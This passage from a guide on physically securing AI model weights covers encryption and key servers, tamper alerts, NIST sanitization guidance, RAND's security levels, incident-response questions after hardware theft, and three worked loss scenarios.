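The operator should keep plaintext weights off local drives, which are the most likely source of a complete copy after a theft. Servers can load the model over the network instead. A 500 GB model takes 40 seconds to load over a 100-gigabit link, if the storage can keep up. If a hundred servers restart together, they need 50 TB, which takes more than eight minutes to load from a storage system that delivers 100 GB per second. To avoid that wait, each server can keep an encrypted copy on its drive and decrypt it only into memory. The operator still has to check caches, crash dumps and container images for plaintext copies that software made automatically.

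The key belongs on a key server in another room or building that accepts requests only from the operator's network, so that a thief who takes the whole machine doesn't get it. But no server can restart while the key server is down. A second key server elsewhere reduces that risk, but gives the operator another machine to protect.

Many servers have a switch that detects when someone opens the lid. The operator can set it to send an alert and cut the power, so that the memory loses power while still warm, before anyone has had a chance to chill it. Cutting the power does little against an interposer, because an attacker usually has to turn the server off to fit one. The alert therefore matters more against tampering. The switch doesn't detect a thief pulling drives from the front of the server, so a missing drive should also trigger an alert.

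False alarms are the main drawback of cutting the power automatically. If a technician opens the wrong server in a cluster that is training a model on 1,000 GPUs, the whole run may stop and return to its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, this wastes half an hour of work on average, or 500 GPU-hours, worth $1,500 at $3 per GPU-hour. Staff could avoid most of these accidents by requesting a maintenance mode before opening a server. An operator who still finds the automatic cutoff too risky can use the alert alone.

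After any maintenance, someone other than the technician should look for unfamiliar devices at the memory slots and PCIe connectors, and compare the parts with earlier photographs and serial numbers. At 20 minutes per server, inspecting 1,000 servers takes about 330 hours, so checking them all every month would take two people working full time. Inspecting only the servers that someone has opened takes much less time, but the operator then relies on lid switches and entry logs to identify them. An inspection also won't reveal a change inside a chip or a memory module that looks genuine.

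### Sanitizing hardware before it leaves

Operators also send accelerators away for repair, warranty exchange or resale, and whoever receives one has the same opportunities as a thief to recover data from it. The operator should therefore sanitize each accelerator before it leaves, which means making it infeasible to recover the data.

The main American guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which the standards agency NIST issued as a draft in July 2025 and in final form that September. The draft describes three methods. Clearing overwrites everything the user can address and protects against simple recovery attempts. Purging prevents recovery even by a state-of-the-art laboratory and may leave the device usable. Destroying also prevents laboratory recovery, but makes the device useless for storage.

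The draft advises most organizations to concentrate on memory that keeps its contents without power. For DRAM and SRAM, NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) accepts removing the power, including any backup batteries, as sanitization. A 2015 Australian government rule, as recorded by the unofficial tracker ismcontrol.pages.dev, lets agencies either overwrite volatile memory or leave it without power for at least 10 minutes. Ten minutes is five times as long as the slowest module in 3mdeb's room-temperature tests took to lose its data. Both rules are old, and an organization that follows NSA policy should check the current edition, the *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026).

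Flash is harder to sanitize because a flash drive keeps spare cells and moves data around to spread the wear, so overwriting can leave old data where the user can't address it. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold one complete 62.5 GB shard and most of another. They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, because it adds very little protection.

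A better method for encrypted drives is cryptographic erase, which makes the data unreadable by destroying the key and usually takes a fraction of a second. It should work on the DGX H100's self-encrypting cache drives even if the administrator never turned on locking. It fails if someone turned on encryption only after storing the weights, or if a backup contains a copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard are more cautious about using it with software encryption, which often stores its keys on the same drive as the data.

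The final version leaves most device-specific instructions to other documents. According to NIST (2025), organizations should follow the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA's specifications or a standard they have approved themselves.

Following this guidance takes very little work for a returned or resold accelerator card. The operator resets the card if it still runs, then leaves it without power for at least ten minutes, which packing and shipping normally ensure. Removing power also works on a card too faulty to accept commands, whereas a faulty drive may have to be destroyed. The card's flash holds firmware and settings, so there are no weights in it to erase. The operator should also remove the card's identity from the key server's list of trusted devices.

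A complete server takes more work to erase. For its PowerEdge XE8545, Dell lists 8 GB of permanent memory in the remote-management controller, in addition to the drives, security chip and storage controller, and each of these needs its own method. An owner with very sensitive weights could destroy the drives and sell the rest, since the GPUs account for most of the value. The draft warns, however, that shooting a hole through a drive can leave parts of it readable, and that shredding and pulverizing suit only the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of modern storage can hold a lot of data.

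Under the draft, hardware also counts as having left the organization's control when it is exchanged under warranty, because the device won't come back. Hardware still counts as under the organization's control if it is repaired elsewhere under a contract that protects the confidentiality of the data, or maintained on site under the organization's supervision. The on-site rule doesn't cover a technician working alone.

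### RAND's attackers and security levels

The most widely used framework for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts. The framework sorts attackers into five classes and gives each a security level (SL), a set of measures that should stop attackers of that class. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

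| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | Physical measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Keep weights mainly in commercial cloud data centers, which have guards |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Admit only authorized people; log visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route; sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example) and hidden devices (monthly) |
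| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Further approval before one or two people can reach the machines; no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent device inspections (weekly, for example) |

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, seven of which involve unauthorized physical access:

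| Way in | RAND's example | What it means for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to a system | Fake janitors installed keystroke recorders at a London bank | A visitor can tamper without stealing anything |
| Planted portable devices | A USB device from a parking lot infected a US military network | An attacker may reach a server without entering the room |
| Devices in other places | A US commerce secretary's laptop, believed copied on a trip to China | Staff laptops may hold weights or passwords |
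| Evading locks and cameras | Hackers took over a security company's cameras | Footage of a theft may be incomplete |
| Defeating protected hardware | Cold boot attacks | The attacker must act before the memory fades |
| Armed break-in | Robbers overpowered a guard in Chicago and took servers | Thieves may take the drives as well |
| Military takeover | Soldiers entered data centers during Myanmar's 2021 coup | Attackers may capture machines that are still running |

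The Chicago robbery was the fourth break-in at the same facility in two years. RAND also cites more than 20,000 reported American data breaches, almost 12 percent of which had some physical element. These facts suggest that operators should take physical theft seriously, though they don't show how often anyone steals model weights this way.

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Someone who takes an accelerator from a machine room is quite likely to be an employee or contractor, so an operator worried about such theft needs at least SL3. RAND also warns that encryption alone won't stop an intruder with physical access, who can leave a device behind and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

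The measures above mostly fit RAND's lower levels. SL2 already requires encrypted weights, a separate system for managing their keys, and monitoring of copies across the network, but not a record of which shard each GPU holds. RAND doesn't ask for a power cut when someone opens a server. The closest equivalent is SL5's tamperproof enclosure around the hardware that holds the weights. RAND recommends that this enclosure meet "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, but the standard has only four levels, so an operator can't follow the recommendation as written.

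SL4 calls for confidential computing that resists physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU confidential computing did not, and current products still seem to fall short, since NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all exclude some physical attacks from what they claim to protect against. An operator who wants SL4 therefore has to protect against those attacks with guards, locks and inspections.

### Guidance since 2024

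AI developers publish frameworks that promise stronger security for more capable models, but RAND found in 2024 that these frameworks didn't yet include concrete security plans. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a 40-person group working toward SL5, estimated that most leading labs had roughly finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, that a few might have parts of SL4, and that some were well behind the rest. Thiergart noted that this information isn't public, so the estimate is one well-placed person's impression, and it is now a year and a half old. Thiergart also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. SL2 forbids this, and a laptop is far easier to steal than a server.

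*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques developers use to build models. They advise organizations that may eventually need the top two levels to start planning now for whatever takes longest, including physical infrastructure and supply-chain checks. An operator can add an alert to an existing server quickly, but adding a second locked door to every route may mean rebuilding the data center. They also note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a stolen model may help a competitor who never runs it.

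### Questions to ask after a loss

The operator should disable the missing machine's credentials before investigating, because doing so costs little if the loss turns out to be harmless. RAND recommends making it easy and blameless for staff to report a missing device, and deactivating the device remotely. Remote deactivation works only if the device connects to a network again, so the operator also has to block its access from the other end. The investigation can then take these questions in order:

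1. When did the machine lose power, and did it come back on? If a monitoring system contacts every server each 30 seconds, its log gives the answer to within half a minute. A power meter on the rack provides a second record. A brief interruption followed by a restart deserves more attention than a long one, because memory may keep its contents through it.
2. What had the machine loaded? The shard record should answer this, and the key server's log shows when the machine last asked for a key. RAND thinks it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful, but warns that a share such as 25 percent might provide dangerous capabilities. One of eight equal shards falls between the two, at 12.5 percent.
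3. What else did the thief take? Drives, backup disks, laptops and written passwords matter more than additional GPUs. An inventory of serial numbers shows whether a drive is missing from a server that still looks complete.
4. Had anyone handled the machine earlier? The relevant records are repair tickets, door logs, lid alerts and unexplained restarts, going back at least to the last trustworthy inspection.
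5. Could the thief have changed the records? A server's own logs leave with it, and an insider may be able to edit the rest. SL4 protects logs in hardware, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. Door logs, power meters and network traffic come from different systems, so it is hard to falsify all of them consistently.

The answers determine how much more the operator has to revoke. A stolen server may hold passwords, keys for remote login, and certificates that prove its identity to other machines. The operator should replace any secret the stolen server shared with other servers and make the key server refuse the stolen server's CPU and GPUs. Disabling an account is better than deleting it, because deletion may erase its history. If someone may have extracted an attestation key from a chip, the operator should also ask the manufacturer to revoke the key's certificate,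 since other companies' systems may still trust it.

Revocation only prevents future access. If the thief has an encrypted model file and its key, giving the key server a new key doesn't make the stolen copy unreadable.

Many systems overwrite their logs after a few days or weeks, so investigators should copy the logs first, then photograph the rack and keep other people away from the neighboring machines. Turning off a server that may contain a recording device erases any malicious software that exists only in memory, but leaving it on may expose more weights. When the weights are valuable, it is usually best to disconnect the server from the network, quickly save whatever is needed from memory, and then cut the power.

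Recovered drives can provide good evidence of what the thief did. Modern NVMe drives count how many times they have started and how much data the host has read. Copying a 500 GB model spread evenly over eight drives would add about 62.5 GB to each drive's read total. The operator can use these counts only if the monitoring system saved them shortly before the theft. Connecting a recovered drive directly to a normal server would change the counts.

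RAND expects operators at SL2 to report severe breaches to law enforcement and affected parties. If the server stored customers' conversations, the operator may also have a legal duty to notify those customers. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that in some jurisdictions, losing control of sensitive information counts as a data breach even if nobody reads it.

### A sealed pallet from a truck

Suppose thieves take a sealed pallet of new GPU modules on its way from a distributor to a data center, and the purchase records show that no operator has ever installed them. In that case, the theft almost certainly exposed no model weights.

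An operator may well mistake a missing GPU for stolen weights, and then announce a leak that never happened or withdraw a model for no reason. Even if the modules turned out to be used, they would be very unlikely to expose weights, because they would have been without power for hours or days. Used servers with their drives still inside could expose weights, because drives keep their data without power.

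The bigger risk is tampering, if the police recover the pallet. Strangers will have had the hardware for days and could have altered it before any weights are loaded onto it. The owner should inspect it as if it had come from an unknown seller, or refuse to install it.

### A server with drives from a shared data center

Suppose an eight-GPU server disappears overnight from a data center that several companies share. It was running a one-trillion-parameter model and had a copy of the model on its data drives. The drives lock when they lose power, but the server stores their passwords on its unencrypted system drive, which is the default in NVIDIA's software.

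The operator should treat the complete model as exposed, with high confidence, because the server may unlock its own drives when the thief plugs it in. It is much less certain that anyone will copy the weights, because the thief may want only to resell the hardware. A buyer could still find the model months later, so the thief's motive shouldn't reassure the operator much.

Staff and contractors from other companies in the building may have had legitimate reasons to be near the rack, so a door log that shows an authorized visitor isn't enough to identify who took the server. The operator should check its remaining servers at the site for missing drives and signs of tampering.

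### A card missing after a maintenance visit

In the third case, a technician works alone on a server for 40 minutes. The next day, staff find that one of its eight PCIe cards is gone. Before the visit, it was serving a model split across all eight cards, and it has been running smaller jobs since.

The missing card almost certainly exposed no weights. It held at most an eighth of the model, and its memory lost that data long before anyone could have read it.

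The server is harder to judge because forty minutes is enough to fit an interposer, copy a drive or install software. Simple theft is more likely, since the card is easy to sell and the published interposer attacks come from research laboratories. Tampering is therefore unlikely, but this judgment deserves low confidence until someone inspects the machine. In the meantime, the operator should stop loading weights onto the server and replace its credentials.

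Overlooking earlier tampering is the more dangerous mistake, because a device left in the server could keep recording after the investigation closes. A missing card makes tampering easier to overlook, since it seems to explain why the server was open and offline. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. If a model were worth that much and had a 1 percent chance of being lost through tampering, the expected loss would be $780,000, far more than the cost of a day's inspection. The operator should also inspect any other machines the technician worked on alone.

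New evidence could overturn each of these verdicts:

| Case | New evidence | Revised verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet | Serial numbers match used servers shipped with their drives | Possible exposure; depends on what the drives held and where the keys were |
| Server | The drive passwords were only on a key server in another building | Weights probably safe, if the system drive held no other copy |
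| Server | Police recover all the drives, and their counters haven't changed | Very probably nobody read them |
| Card | A return record shows that the technician sent the card in for warranty exchange | No theft, but the unsupervised visit still calls for an inspection |
| Card | Inspectors find an unfamiliar board under a memory module | Treat every model and key the server has handled since the visit as exposed |
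| Card | The network log shows a 500 GB upload during the visit | Probably a stolen copy of the full model |
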